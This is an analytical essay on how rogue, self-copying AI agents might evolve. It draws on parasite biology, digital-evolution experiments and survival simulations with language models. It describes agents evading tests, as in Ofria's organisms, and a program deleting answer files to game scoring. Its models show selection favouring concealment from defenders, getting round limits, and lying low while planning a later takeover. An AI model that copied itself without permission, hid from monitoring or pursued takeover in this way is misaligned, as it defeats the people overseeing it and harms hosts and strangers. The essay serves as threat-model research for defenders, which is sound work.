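Restoring a backup undoes every change since the backup, good or bad. An agent that went back from June to its March version would recover a tool it had broken in April, but it would lose anything it had learned in May about avoiding a new detection method. Keeping many dated versions reduces the loss. With 64 of them, an agent could find when a lasting fault appeared by running about six tests, each halving the range of versions left to check. It would then need to work out which later changes were worth putting back. Harris's locked copies are a related safeguard. They keep running unchanged beside the agents that redesign themselves. In his model, if each program has at least a 5% chance of producing a locked copy, locked copies never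 fall below 5% of the population after the first generation. Unlike a stored file, a locked copy must keep paying for its server.

Downloading a fresh model removes any damage to the weights, but also everything the lineage gained by fine-tuning. Prompts, code and notes survive, though they may suit the new model less well. The new model might still be better overall because its developers had improved it in the meantime. The lineage would then become more capable without having evolved. Two lineages that downloaded the same model would have identical weights again.

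Decay is therefore a weak defence against capable agents with access to backups and the open internet, but a stronger one against prompts that models rewrite as they spread and against small lineages that can't reach clean copies. Repair also limits evolution, because a lineage that replaced its model every few months would stay competent but have little time to build up dangerous traits in its weights.

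### Measuring capability over many generations

Researchers could test this with the same kind of unsupervised, hundred-generation experiment that would show whether goals last. One group of agents would have no means of repair. Others could test their copies, restore backups or download a clean model from a local store. The researchers would test each generation on hidden tasks, including rare but essential ones such as moving to a new machine.

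Slow decay is easy to miss over a few generations. Suppose an agent solves half of 200 test tasks, and each generation of its descendants loses 0.5% of the previous one's ability. After three generations, the score would have dropped by less than one percentage point, while chance alone would commonly move it by three or four. After a hundred generations, the score would be about 30%, a drop too large to be explained by chance.

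Researchers would need many separate lineages in each group, since one bad edit can ruin a lineage. They should also record which abilities the agents lost, because an agent could keep the same average score while losing the one skill it needed to copy itself.

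## Whether selection would favour agents that aim to replicate

Selection acts on what agents do, so their goals matter only through the behaviour those goals produce. An agent that wants to copy itself but cannot will leave no copies. A rogue population could therefore come to consist of agents that replicate very well but do not value copies for their own sake. Their goals would affect whether they kept replicating when conditions changed. An agent that copied itself to earn money might stop once copying no longer earned any, while one that valued copies would continue. The evidence on which kind would spread comes from arithmetic, digital evolution and simulations with language models.

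### Three reasons to replicate

Rogue agents could copy themselves for different reasons. One might value having copies of itself. Another might want to raise money for a cause, and copy itself because more copies earn more. A third might copy itself because a criminal told it to keep 50 copies running. While servers are cheap and few copies exist, all three may behave identically and so have the same fitness.

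Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, makes a similar point about training. In its "behavioral selection model", we should expect an AI to have motivations that lead to behaviour that causes those same motivations to be selected. More than one kind of motivation can do this. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes three families that can all produce the fittest behaviour:

- Fitness-seekers want to be selected, or want something that leads closely to it, such as a high reward in training.
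- Schemers want something that being selected would help them achieve.
- Kludges are mixtures of more distant motives that happen to add up to the right behaviour.

In the case of copying, the agent that values copies is a fitness-seeker and the fundraiser is a schemer. The criminal's agent is closest to a kludge, since it only follows instructions. So is an agent that pays its bills because it is conscientious, backs up its files because it is careful, and starts the backup whenever the original stops responding.

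Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* argues that the misalignment of current models increasingly resembles fitness-seeking, by which it means motives centred on doing well in training and evaluations. Fitness in a rogue population is different because it depends on replication, and a model that aims for high test scores has no particular reason to aim for copies of itself on rented servers.

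The three agents would act differently once copying stopped serving their other aims.

| Situation | Agent that values copies | Agent raising money for a cause | Agent told to keep 50 copies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A cheap server becomes available | Copies itself | Copies itself if the copy would make a profit | Copies itself if fewer than 50 are running |
| New copies would lose money, but the agent has savings | Spends its savings on copies | Stops copying | Copies itself up to the limit |
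| The agent could donate its savings to the cause | Keeps them | Donates them | Keeps them |
| The criminal orders a halt | Carries on | Carries on | Stops |

Selection can favour the agent that values copies only if acting differently from the others leaves it with more surviving copies. It would easily outgrow the agent with a limit of 50. Its advantage over the fundraiser is less certain, because an agent that spent its savings on unprofitable copies might go bankrupt and lose all its copies.

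*Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* adds that AIs that behave almost identically in training can behave very differently in deployment, depending on what motivated them. It also says that the model leaves out reflection. A rogue agent that thought carefully about its goals might revise them, and its descendants would then have goals that selection had not produced.

### What it costs to have another goal

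Suppose every agent earns enough to multiply by 1.10 a generation if it spends its whole surplus on copies. An agent that spends a fifth of the surplus on another goal multiplies by 1.08. Agents without another goal therefore have an advantage of about 1.85% per generation. If they start as 1% of the population, they reach half of it after about 250 generations (ln 99 / ln(1.10/1.08)).

The time depends heavily on how much the other goal costs.

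| Share of surplus spent on the other goal | Growth per generation | Generations until agents without it reach 50% | If a generation lasts a day | If a generation lasts a week |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All of it | 1.00 | 48 | 7 weeks | 11 months |
| 50% | 1.05 | 99 | 3 months | 1.9 years |
| 20% | 1.08 | 250 | 8 months | 4.8 years |
| 5% | 1.095 | 1,009 | 2.8 years | 19 years |
| 1% | 1.099 | 5,052 | 14 years | 97 years |

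A rogue population probably wouldn't stay the same for 250 generations. Suppose the difference in goals lay in the weights, and every agent switched to a newer model after six months. By then, the agents without another goal would have reached only about 22% of the population if a generation took a day, and less than 2% if it took a week. The switch would then erase the difference, though a goal written in the prompt could survive it.

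Growth would also slow as the population ran out of machines. The effect on selection would depend on how much agents use for their other goals. If they use a fifth of whatever surplus they have, their disadvantage would shrink along with the surplus. With growth rates of 1.02 and 1.016, the takeover would need about 1,170 generations. But if the goal takes a fixed amount of resources, agents that have it would start to die out as soon as the others could only just replace themselves.

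The first agent whose only goal is to replicate would probably have its line die out by chance before its descendants reached 1% of the population. In a population of steady size, a standard approximation gives a single agent with a 1.85% advantage a roughly 4% chance of founding a lasting line.

The example also assumes that having another goal can only slow an agent's growth, which might not be true. An agent that cared about doing good work for its customers might earn more than one that cared only about copies. An agent with a distant goal could also put everything into growth now and start spending on that goal later. For 200 generations, the fundraiser could behave exactly like the agent that values copies, and selection couldn't favour either over the other in that time. The arithmetic shows selection against agents that spend on other goals now, but it doesn't show selection against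 all agents that have such goals.

### What evolved in digital organisms

Tom Ray's Tierra system shows that replicators can spread and improve without aiming at anything. Ray wrote a first program that could copy itself, and made copying unreliable so that mutations would arise. The system removed the oldest programs and those that made the most errors. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) reports that Tierra produced complex ecologies the first time it ran without crashing, though Ray had expected to spend perhaps years adjusting it first.

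The parasites could arise from a single mutation. Programs in Tierra find their own parts by searching for short patterns called templates. In the ancestor, the template 1 1 0 0 marked the copying procedure and 1 1 1 0 marked the end of the program. Ray explains in *parasites* that changing one bit of one instruction turns the first template into the second. A program with this mutation finds the end marker at the start of its copying procedure, so it measures its length as 45 instructions and copies only those into its offspring. The offspring is a parasite because it lacks the copying procedure.

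The parasites copied themselves faster because they were short, but only while they could find hosts. As parasites became common, hosts became scarcer and more parasites failed to reproduce, so the numbers of both could rise and fall in cycles. The University of Delaware's Messenger reported that the original program had 80 instructions, while its smallest descendant had 22 and reproduced almost six times as fast. If one program divides six times while another divides once, and nothing else limits the faster one, it can grow from 1% to half of the population in less than one and a half of the slower program's generations. This selection is far stronger than a rogue agent would face for pursuing a goal that uses a fifth of its surplus.

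Other cases that Lehman and colleagues collected show that selection can reward the right behaviour even when it has the wrong cause. In one experiment, simulated agents had to learn which foods were poisonous, but some of the best performers ignored the food almost entirely. The researchers had always alternated edible and poisonous items, and these agents had evolved to treat each item as the opposite of the last. An agent that had learned which foods were poisonous would have behaved the same way until someone shuffled the order.

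In the case closest to a safety test, Charles Ofria tried to stop a population of digital organisms from evolving to replicate faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, he paused the system, measured the mutant in a separate test environment and deleted it if it replicated faster than its parent. Replication rates held steady for a while and then rose. The organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received the inputs that Ofria used in every test.

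Ofria then made the test inputs as random as those in the main environment. The organisms began to sometimes skip the tasks that sped up their replication. One that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test and a 50% chance of replicating faster afterwards. Ofria finally succeeded by tracking replication rates along each lineage in the main environment and removing any organism that was about to outpace its ancestors. None of the organisms knew they were being tested, and their behaviour spread because it led to more copies. Deception could spread in Harris's model for the same reason.

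Evolution can produce striking behaviour that selection did not favour. Lehman and colleagues describe GenProg, a system that evolves repairs for faulty software. In one run, a program deleted the files that held the correct answers, after which the scoring system gave every program a perfect score. The deletion fooled the experimenters but gave the program no advantage over the others.

The 32 anecdotes are also a "greatest hits" collection that the organisers chose from 90 submissions, so they show what can happen but give little evidence of how often it does.

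The general lesson applies to language-model agents because any heritable behaviour that leads to more surviving copies can spread, whatever produced it. Ofria's experience also suggests that defenders should measure how fast a lineage grows outside tests, as well as how its members behave in them.

The speed and the starting point carry over much less well. One evolved circuit in the collection took 5,000 generations to develop, which would be almost 14 years at one generation a day. Ray designed Tierra's instructions so that programs would tolerate mutations, and a single changed bit could turn a program into a parasite. Few changes that small would have such a large effect on a rogue agent's weights. Tierra's programs could also copy themselves faster by dropping instructions, whereas deleting a goal from a language model wouldn't make the file any smaller. Language models also start with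 much learned behaviour, which may include behaviour that looks like a drive to survive.

### Language models under survival pressure

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Atsushi Masumori and Takashi Ikegami put agents on a grid modelled on Sugarscape, a simulation from the 1990s. An agent used two units of energy to move and one to stay put. It gained 50 units by finding an energy source and used 150 to reproduce. An agent that ran out of energy died. The instructions listed the possible actions, including sharing energy and killing other agents to take their energy, but didn't tell agents to survive.

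The harshest test placed two agents next to each other with 20 units each and no other source of energy. GPT-4o attacked in 83% of trials, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash attacked in 50%. The other five models never attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83% of trials.

Adding one sentence that told the agent it was a player in a simulation game cut GPT-4o's attack rate to 17%. Masumori and Ikegami think this suggests that its aggression in the original version came from a genuine survival instinct. The drop could equally show that the model's behaviour depends on the kind of story the prompt suggests. The same sentence left Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate at 50% and reduced Gemini 2.5 Flash's to zero. The published averages and spreads are consistent with six trials per condition, which would mean that GPT-4o went from five attacks to one. A gap at least that large would occur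 by chance about 8% of the time.

Another test told agents to collect treasure within 20 steps. When the route was safe, GPT-4o always complied. When the route ran through poison that the instructions called deadly, GPT-4o complied in only a third of trials, and so did three smaller models. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro complied every time. Refusing to cross might show self-preservation, but an agent might also refuse because it thought the poison would stop it from reaching the treasure.

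Selection can't explain any of this behaviour. In the two-agent test, neither agent could reproduce, because each had 20 units and needed 150. Agents did reproduce in the larger simulations, but every agent in a run used the same model, and the study describes no inherited differences. Masumori and Ikegami attribute the behaviour to the models' training text, because people who write about decisions and scarce resources tend to take survival for granted. This explanation is plausible, and it fits Drexler's view that models imitate people who want to stay alive. The prompt may also have contributed, since it mentioned death, listed each agent's parents and descendants, and included reproduction among a handful of possible moves.

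The results are therefore compatible with Boudry's claim that a deployed model has no stake in being copied, because a model can imitate self-preservation without gaining anything from it. They also suggest that a rogue population wouldn't need thousands of generations to acquire survival behaviour, because some of its first members might already have it.

Researchers could test this by modifying the experiment to put GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku agents in the same world and give each offspring its parent's model. If the model that attacked or reproduced more readily came to dominate across many runs, its behaviour may have helped it spread. In a control version, each newborn would get one of the two models at random, so agents could not pass on their model's behaviour. The world would need to be larger than the original, which held at most 60 agents in the runs with attacks. In a population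 that small, a 2% advantage would be hard to distinguish from luck.

### Whether competition removes safer variants

The 2026 survey *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* argues that competition within a population of agents gradually eliminates the safer variants. Safety checks take time and cause an agent to turn down some profitable work, so agents without them perform better. The survey warns that this could happen even if every agent passed its safety tests, and calls the result a "Simpson's paradox of safety".

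Simpson's paradox is a statistical effect in which a trend appears within every group but reverses when the groups are combined. A made-up example shows how it could apply here. Suppose careful agents cause harm in one of every 10,000 tasks and hasty agents in nine of every 10,000, and the test passes any agent with a rate below ten in 10,000. Careful agents start as 90% of the population, so the average is 1.8 harmful tasks in 10,000. The number of careful agents grows by 8% per generation and the number of hasty agents by 10%, so after about 240 generations hasty agents make up 90% of the population. Over the same period, the careful agents' rate falls to 0.9 and the hasty agents' rate to eight. The average still rises to about 7.3, even though every agent would have passed the test throughout.

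The argument is valid if safety reduces fitness, but the survey has no data on competing populations. As evidence that safety is a disadvantage, it cites a 2025 study in which safety training made models worse at reasoning. It is unclear whether worse reasoning would reduce the number of copies that survive.

The survey's own experiments tested whether an attack on one agent lasts. The researchers ran 40 attacks against two agent frameworks, OpenClaw and Hermes. Hermes automatically turns its experience into new skills, and all 40 attacks left lasting changes by that route. OpenClaw asked a person to approve each change, which blocked all 40. Harmful changes can therefore persist in a form that copies might inherit, but the experiments can't show that safer agents would lose, because no agents competed.

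Pilgrim and colleagues' simulated markets are a closer comparison. In them, competition either eliminated careful calculation among agents or made it more common, depending on whether agents bore the consequences of their mistakes. A rogue agent seldom faces consequences for harming strangers unless the harm leads somebody to shut it down.

The survey also predicts that unsafe variants will stay contained below a tipping point and take over above it, because dominant variants get more chances to reproduce. But a common variant makes more copies in total simply because it has more members. A tipping point requires each agent to do better when others of its kind are common, as might happen if they shared stolen passwords. The careful-and-hasty example has no such threshold, so hasty agents would tend to spread from any share large enough to avoid dying out by chance.

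### Goals that cost too little to remove

An agent might keep some of the goals it acquired in training, even after years of copying itself without permission, because those goals hardly affect how many copies it leaves. A preference for polite emails, for example, adds only a few words. In the earlier table, a goal that used 1% of an agent's surplus would take about 5,000 generations to fall from 99% of the population to half. In a population of fewer than about 1,100 agents, chance would affect that goal's spread more than selection would.

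Experiments in digital evolution offer some indirect support. In a system called Aevol, organisms could release a substance that helped their neighbours but harmed the producer. Researchers kept the harm small until the behaviour had evolved, then increased it. Lehman and colleagues report that most populations soon stopped producing the substance, but some kept producing it every time the researchers repeated the second stage. In those populations, the genes for the substance often overlapped with genes for essential functions, so a mutation that removed one was likely to damage the other. A language model's willingness to help people might similarly be linked to its ability to follow instructions, which a rogue agent would need.

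Another of their cases suggests a limit to this protection. A simulated swimming creature had a small, useless fin on its back. The fin had begun as a large block, and because mutations in that system could shrink or move body parts but never delete them, the block shrank to the smallest size allowed and moved to where it was least in the way. In Tierra, where mutations could leave instructions out, much shorter programs evolved. Unwanted traits therefore last longer when no available change can remove them completely.

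Rogue agents could remove some of the goals and safeguards they were given fairly cleanly. An agent can delete a line from its prompt in seconds, and people already publish open-weight models with the safeguards removed. Trained goals would probably last longest in lineages that copied their weights exactly and had no reason to change them.

A goal can also hinder replication only occasionally. An agent that refused to threaten people might be at no disadvantage for months, until a threat was the only way to keep its server. Selection would act against the refusal only on such occasions. The rest of the time, selection wouldn't preserve the refusal either, because if an agent lost it through careless fine-tuning, its copies would do just as well.

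## How much harm and how much concealment selection would favour

How heavily a rogue agent uses its host (the machine, account or agent whose resources it runs on) affects how many copies it leaves. An agent that runs a stolen server at full power can copy itself quickly, but the owner may soon notice the bill, while an agent that uses only spare capacity copies itself more slowly and may keep the server for a year. Biologists have studied a similar trade-off in parasites for more than forty years, and they call the damage a parasite does to its host virulence. For a rogue agent, virulence is the rate at which it loses hosts because of its own activity. Nobody has measured this rate, so the evidence comes from mathematical models and from experiments on viruses and other parasites.

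### Why parasites don't always become milder

Biologists once expected parasites to become harmless in time, because a parasite that kills its host loses its home. *Reconciling Pasteur and Darwin to control infectious diseases* traces this belief to the pathologist Theobald Smith, though it adds that his theory was more complex than most accounts suggest. In 1982 Roy Anderson and Robert May proposed a different approach, which was to ask how many new infections each infected host causes. Cressler, McLeod and colleagues (2015), in *The adaptive evolution of virulence*, give the answer for a simple model as

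R0 = βS / (μ + ν + γ)

where β is the transmission rate and S is the density of hosts that can still catch the disease. Infections end when the host dies of something else (at rate μ), dies of the disease (ν) or recovers (γ).

If each of these could change independently, the most successful parasite would do no harm. But a parasite that multiplies faster inside its host tends to spread more easily and do more damage, so β and ν rise together. A harmless strain may spread too slowly to compete, while a very deadly one kills its hosts too soon to spread widely. According to *Myxoma Virus and the Leporipoxviruses*, May and Anderson pointed out that a harmless end state can arise only if virulence affects neither transmission nor the length of infection.

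The result also depends on the shape of the trade-off. *The virulence–transmission relationship in an obligate killer* explains that intermediate virulence does best if each increase in virulence adds less transmission than the last. If each increase adds more than the last, the most virulent strain does best.

### Myxoma virus in rabbits

The classic example is myxoma virus, which researchers released in Australia in 1950 to control European rabbits. It causes only a harmless skin growth in its natural host, a South American rabbit, but it killed about 99.8% of the European rabbits it infected. Slightly milder strains came to dominate within two years, according to *Evolutionary History and Attenuation of Myxoma Virus on Two Continents*, even though people kept releasing highly virulent virus. These strains still killed 90% to 99% of infected rabbits.

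Mosquitoes and fleas carry myxoma virus from the skin of one rabbit to another, so a strain spreads best if it reaches high concentrations in the skin and the rabbit stays alive. The original virus killed rabbits in 10 to 12 days. *Divergent Evolutionary Pathways of Myxoma Virus in Australia* (Kerr, Cattadori and colleagues, 2022) reports that most strains from 1951 to 1980 were milder, but still killed 60% to 95% of infected rabbits, typically in 17 to 28 days.

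Meanwhile, the rabbits were evolving resistance. Researchers measured this by infecting wild rabbits with one standard strain, and *Quantifying resistance to myxomatosis in wild rabbits produces novel evolutionary insights* reports that the strain killed a smaller share of them after each annual outbreak. The virus then became more virulent again. Some strains from the 1990s killed laboratory rabbits faster than the original strain had. When Kerr and colleagues tested five strains from 2012 on laboratory rabbits without resistance, three killed every rabbit within 13 days.

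Kerr and colleagues think the virus was adapting to overcome the rabbits' resistance. They also warn that the recent strains cause a different disease, in which the immune system collapses and bacteria invade the body, so their virulence grades aren't directly comparable with those of earlier strains. Still, the history shows that virulence can fall and then rise again as hosts change. Rogue agents that have adapted to well-defended machines might likewise do more damage on poorly defended ones.

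### Evidence for and against the trade-off

Evidence for the theory from other parasites is mixed. Wargo, Kurath and colleagues (2021), in *Virus shedding kinetics and unconventional virulence tradeoffs*, measured viral shedding in infected trout and found that the results didn't fit the classical theory. *The roles of environmental variation and parasite survival in virulence–transmission relationships* compared 22 studies of parasites that spread through the environment and found no common relationship between virulence and transmission. Cressler and colleagues say part of the problem is that the theory concerns rates of death, transmission and recovery, but experimenters often measure things like weight loss or anaemia instead.

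Kennedy (2023) offers another explanation in *Death is overrated*, where he argues that most diseases kill too few hosts for death to limit virulence. In his model, a common cold virus that became 1% more infectious could spread even if it began killing about 1% of the people it infected. No cold virus is known to have done this, so something else must be limiting virulence, and Kennedy suggests it is detection. People who feel ill stay at home, and others avoid them. If a fraction *D* of infections are detected, and detection reduces transmission from those hosts by a fraction *f*, then R0 falls by a fraction *fD*.

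During the 2009 influenza pandemic, people with flu-like symptoms had about 75% fewer contacts a day. If 40% of infected people cut their contacts this much, R0 would fall by 30%, as much as if the disease killed 30% of those it infected. Rogue agents might similarly lose more machines by attracting attention than by ruining them, so a model of these agents should include detection.

### A model of exploitation

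In the comparison with disease, transmission corresponds to setting up new copies. An agent can lose its host through its own activity, for instance by overloading it, or because somebody finds the agent and shuts it down. It can also lose the host for unrelated reasons, such as the owner replacing an old server.

Let *a* be the agent's level of exploitation, measured by the daily rate at which its own activity costs it its host. Let *m* be the daily rate at which it loses hosts for other reasons. The agent then keeps a host for an average of 1/(*m* + *a*) days. Suppose it makes 2√*a* copies a day, so that quadrupling exploitation doubles the rate of copying. Its lifetime number of copies is

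R = 2√*a* / (*m* + *a*)

An agent leaves the most copies when *a* = *m*. Raising exploitation by 1% always raises the rate of copying by about 0.5%, but it shortens the agent's stay by less than 0.5% when *a* is below *m* and by more than 0.5% when *a* is above *m*. If *m* is 0.1 a day, an agent at the best level, *a* = 0.1, leaves about 3.2 copies. An agent that exploits its host a quarter as much, or four times as much, leaves about 2.5.

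Doubling *m* doubles the best level of exploitation, because an agent that will probably lose its host soon anyway gains little by preserving it. If exploitation also attracts attention, so that defenders find and remove agents at an additional rate of *k* times *a*, the best level falls to *m*/(1 + *k*).

| Causes of loss | Best exploitation per day | Average days on a host | Lifetime copies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
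| The agent's own activity, and other causes at 0.1 a day | 0.10 | 5 | 3.2 |
| The same, with other causes doubled to 0.2 a day | 0.20 | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| Other causes at 0.1 a day, and detection at four times *a* | 0.02 | 5 | 1.4 |

Defenders who wiped servers at random would therefore select for hasty agents, while those who targeted conspicuous agents would select for restrained ones. Both policies would reduce the number of copies.

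Cressler and colleagues report similar predictions for parasites. When more hosts die of other causes, virulence should rise, unless virulence affects those deaths. For example, if sicker animals are easier for predators to catch, lower virulence can evolve. Experiments on the first prediction have had mixed results. In several, parasites evolved to be more virulent when researchers cut their hosts' lives short. But in one study, the parasite evolved to be less virulent when researchers replaced 80% of the hosts, which later theorists attributed to weaker competition between strains inside each host.

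The square root is also only an assumption. If copying rises with *a* to the power *p*, the best level of exploitation without detection is *pm*/(1 − *p*). With *m* at 0.1, the best level is 0.025 if *p* is 0.2 and 0.4 if *p* is 0.8. If *p* is 1 or more, more exploitation is always better. For any *p* between 0 and 1, doubling *m* still doubles the best level, and detection divides it by 1 + *k*. The model therefore predicts the direction of selection more reliably than the amount of exploitation that would evolve.

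### Where the comparison with parasites fails

An agent that pays for its computing may not harm its host at all. A hosting company gains from a customer who rents more servers, so heavy use could make the agent more welcome. It would lose its host when its money ran out or when somebody complained about how it earned that money.

An agent may also harm people who have nothing to do with its host. An agent that defrauds strangers from a rented server could do a great deal of damage before anyone connected the fraud to the server. The model describes how selection would act on behaviour that makes an agent lose its host, but it doesn't cover harm that has no effect on the agent's survival, which selection wouldn't reduce.

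An agent may also survive the loss of its host if it has stored a backup elsewhere. The nearest biological equivalent is a parasite that can wait outside the body for a new host. Cressler and colleagues report that most models predict higher virulence in such parasites, because they lose less when the host dies. A comparison of 16 human respiratory pathogens supported this prediction. The pathogens that cause smallpox and tuberculosis, for example, are deadly and survive for a long time outside the body. But a comparison of 16 viruses that infect bacteria found that those able to survive longer outside the host were less virulent.

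Finally, an agent could adjust how heavily it exploits each machine, using little power on a closely watched one and much more on a neglected one. Selection would then act on how well agents judged the risk of detection rather than on a fixed level of exploitation.

### Growing populations

The number of copies an agent makes in its lifetime is the right measure of success when the population is steady. In a growing population, timing also matters, because early copies soon make copies of their own. With plenty of free hosts and no detection, the population in the model grows fastest when *a* is 1, ten times the best level for a steady population.

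An agent at this level keeps its host for less than a day and leaves only 1.8 copies, compared with 3.2 for a restrained agent whose *a* is 0.1. But agents at this level multiply at a net rate of 0.90 a day, and the restrained ones at 0.43. If the faster-growing agents started as 1% of the population, they would make up half of it in about ten days.

The advantage would reverse once free hosts ran short. If restrained agents could only just replace themselves, hasty ones would leave an average of about 0.6 surviving copies each and start to die out. Cressler and colleagues describe a similar reversal in an experiment with two strains of a virus that infects bacteria. The more virulent strain dominated early in the epidemic, and the milder one won as more of the bacteria became infected. A mathematical model had predicted both stages.

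Random removal wouldn't change the best level of exploitation during growth, because it would slow hasty and restrained agents equally. Detection would still favour restraint. With *k* at 4, agents with an *a* of 0.04 would grow fastest, instead of those with an *a* of 1.

Selection also favours less harmful parasites when they can spread only to nearby hosts. A virulent strain then uses up the hosts around it and has nowhere to spread, as several experiments on bacteria and their viruses have shown. An agent that could reach vulnerable machines anywhere on the internet would rarely run out of hosts in this way.

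### Several lineages on one host

An agent that shares a host with an unrelated lineage gains less from restraint, because its rival may use up whatever it saves. Suppose two agents run on the same server and either can cause both to lose it. In the model without detection, each does best by setting its exploitation at *m* plus the other's. If *m* is 0.1 and one agent is at 0.1, the other does best at 0.2, and the first then does best at 0.3. The model sets no limit on this escalation, but a real server's capacity would.

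Two exact copies that exploit their host equally would each do best at a level of 0.05, so together they would use the host no harder than one agent alone. Cressler and colleagues report the same general prediction for parasites, that closely related strains should evolve restraint and unrelated strains that compete for resources should become more virulent. In experiments on rodent malaria, the most virulent strain dominated mixed infections.

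Sharing a host can reduce harm when the damage depends on cooperation. Some bacteria release molecules that gather iron for every bacterium nearby. Other strains use the iron without helping to collect it, and infections that contain these strains kill fewer hosts.

### Controls that protect the host but leave the agent running

Some measures that protect hosts could make agents more harmful, as biologists first worked out for vaccines. An imperfect, or leaky, vaccine keeps an infected animal alive without stopping it from spreading the disease. In *Imperfect vaccination*, Gandon, Mackinnon and colleagues concluded from a model that vaccines that slow a parasite's growth inside its host select for higher virulence, while those that prevent infection select against it.

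The best-known test involved Marek's disease, a viral illness of chickens. In *Imperfect Vaccination Can Enhance the Transmission of Highly Virulent Pathogens* (2015), Read, Baigent and colleagues infected vaccinated and unvaccinated birds with one of five strains. The two deadliest strains killed every unvaccinated bird within ten days, before the birds had shed much virus. Vaccinated birds infected with these strains lived much longer, so they shed several orders of magnitude more virus in total. With the mildest strain, vaccinated birds shed less in total than unvaccinated ones.

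In a second experiment, each group of infected birds lived with ten healthy, unvaccinated ones. The two deadliest strains spread to none of these companions when the infected birds were unvaccinated, but infected and killed all of them when the infected birds were vaccinated.

Read and colleagues stress that this doesn't show that vaccination originally made the disease so deadly. *The industrialization of farming may be driving virulence evolution* points to the crowded poultry farms of the early 1960s, which came before the first vaccines. *Livestock disease resilience* describes a later experiment in which unvaccinated birds were less likely to fall ill when housed with vaccinated, infected birds than with unvaccinated, infected ones.

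For rogue agents, the equivalent of a leaky vaccine would be a measure that protects a machine from overload without removing the agent. Suppose it halves the rate at which agents lose their hosts at any given level of exploitation. In the model without detection, the best level of exploitation for the agent doubles from 0.1 to 0.2. Agents that evolved on protected machines would ruin unprotected ones twice as fast as before. A measure that instead stopped half of all new copies from starting would halve the number of copies and leave the best level at 0.1.

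Bull and Antia (2022), in *Which 'imperfect vaccines' encourage the evolution of higher virulence?*, doubt that the Marek's result applies widely. Human vaccines have been in use for almost a century without causing a major rise in virulence, although whooping cough may be a partial exception. They also note that a parasite can respond to a control in two ways. It can grow faster to compensate, which makes it more dangerous to unprotected hosts, or it can escape the control, which need not make it more dangerous. Microbes usually become resistant to drugs by escaping them. A capable agent would probably also look for a way around a limit before trying to work harder within it. If it found one, defenders would lose the benefit of the limit, but the agent would be no more destructive elsewhere.

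### Selection for concealment

Detection favours restraint only while heavy exploitation makes an agent easier to find. Kennedy similarly argues that better detection of disease could select for milder strains as long as detection and virulence remain linked. Concealment weakens the link between exploitation and detection, because the same level of exploitation attracts less attention. The model represents this by giving more concealed agents a lower *k*.

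Suppose concealment reduces a lineage's *k* from 4 to 1. Its best level of exploitation rises from 0.02 to 0.05, and an agent at that level leaves about 2.2 copies instead of 1.4. Selection would favour concealment even if it slowed copying by as much as 37%. Because concealment would also let the lineage exploit its hosts more heavily, selection for it could undo the restraint that detection had produced.

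An agent can hide without intending to, as Ofria's digital organisms did. It might escape notice because it inherited a habit of working slowly. A capable agent could also hide on purpose.

Defenders can affect which kind of concealment selection favours. If they look only for heavy computer use, selection favours agents that use little computing, including any that use it to commit serious fraud. If they look for fraud or copying, an agent has to do less of it or hide it, which may be harder than using less computing.

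### Lying low and takeover

In the essay *Darwin's LLMs*, the blogger bturtel predicts that selection would favour escaped AIs that copy themselves slowly, use few resources, avoid notice and encourage people to build more computers, rather than AIs that try to take over. The prediction rests partly on the claim that viruses tend to become less lethal, the old belief that Anderson and May challenged. *Virulence Evolution in Host Populations with Heterogeneous Immune Responses* notes that experiments have not confirmed any such universal trend.

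The risk of detection is a better reason to expect selection to favour lying low. In the model, restraint does best when defenders target conspicuous agents, the population is steady and unrelated lineages seldom share a host. An early outbreak might meet none of these conditions. There would be many vulnerable machines, and defenders might not yet know what to look for, so agents that replicated quickly could spread first. They would also be the easiest to notice, and the agents that survived the defenders' response would probably be better hidden.

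Selection can't favour takeover itself until some lineage has gained descendants from attempting it. But it could favour abilities that would help, such as gathering resources and avoiding detection. An agent with foresight could also lie low because it planned to take over later, and until then it would look just like one with no such plan. Restraint might not last. If agents disabled the detection in the model's third case, the best level of exploitation would rise from 0.02 to 0.1. According to the essay, the worst outbreak would be a late one, after AI had stopped needing people but before people had built defences.

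The essay also argues that evolution selects against parasites that wipe out their hosts. This holds when the parasite that does the damage is the one that loses its host. But the people who run power stations and data centres support every rogue agent, so harming them would hurt the whole population. Suppose a trait lets an agent make 5% more copies, but each agent with the trait lowers every agent's survival by 0.01%. Agents with the trait would always outgrow those without it, so it would spread. Once all the agents in a population of 10,000 had it, their survival would have fallen by about 63%.

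## Cooperation and conflict among rogue agents

A trait that harms the whole population can spread because each agent that has it suffers only a small part of the harm. Selection can also work against helping, because it leaves the helper worse off and benefits another agent. Rogue agents could help one another by sharing passwords, warning of a hosting company's new checks or paying the bill of an agent that had run out of money. They could also take over each other's servers. Biologists have worked out when selection favours each kind of behaviour. For AI agents, the evidence consists of simulated games, a mathematical model and a real incident in which hundreds of agents cooperated without reproducing.

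### Hamilton's rule

In 1964 the biologist William Hamilton showed how selection can favour helping others at one's own expense. A tendency to help can spread if the help goes mostly to others that have the same tendency. Hamilton's rule states that selection favours helping when

*rb* > *c*

Here *c* is the fitness the helper loses, *b* is the fitness the recipient gains, and *r* is the relatedness between them. Relatedness here measures how much more likely the recipient is than a random member of the population to share the helper's tendency to help.

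The rule follows from a simple model in which every agent has one partner. With probability *r* the partner is of the same type, and otherwise it is drawn at random from a population in which a share *p* are helpers. A helper receives help with probability *r* + (1 − *r*)*p*, and a non-helper with probability (1 − *r*)*p*. Helpers therefore receive *rb* more than non-helpers on average and lose *c* by helping, whatever the value of *p*.

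If helping means an agent makes 0.05 fewer copies of itself and its partner makes 0.20 more, helping spreads when *r* is above 0.25. Full siblings have an *r* of 0.5 and first cousins 0.125, so selection would favour helping a sibling in this case but not a cousin. Exact copies have an *r* of 1, so selection favours helping whenever the partner gains more copies than the helper loses. This is the main reason to expect exact copies to cooperate when they live among other lineages.

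The rule describes what selection favours, which may differ from how agents already behave. In Masumori and Ikegami's simulation, two GPT-4o agents that were short of energy usually fought, although they ran on the same model. In a population of exact copies, selection couldn't change such behaviour. Helping also achieves less when machines are scarce, because the agent it saves may take a server that another member of the lineage would have used.

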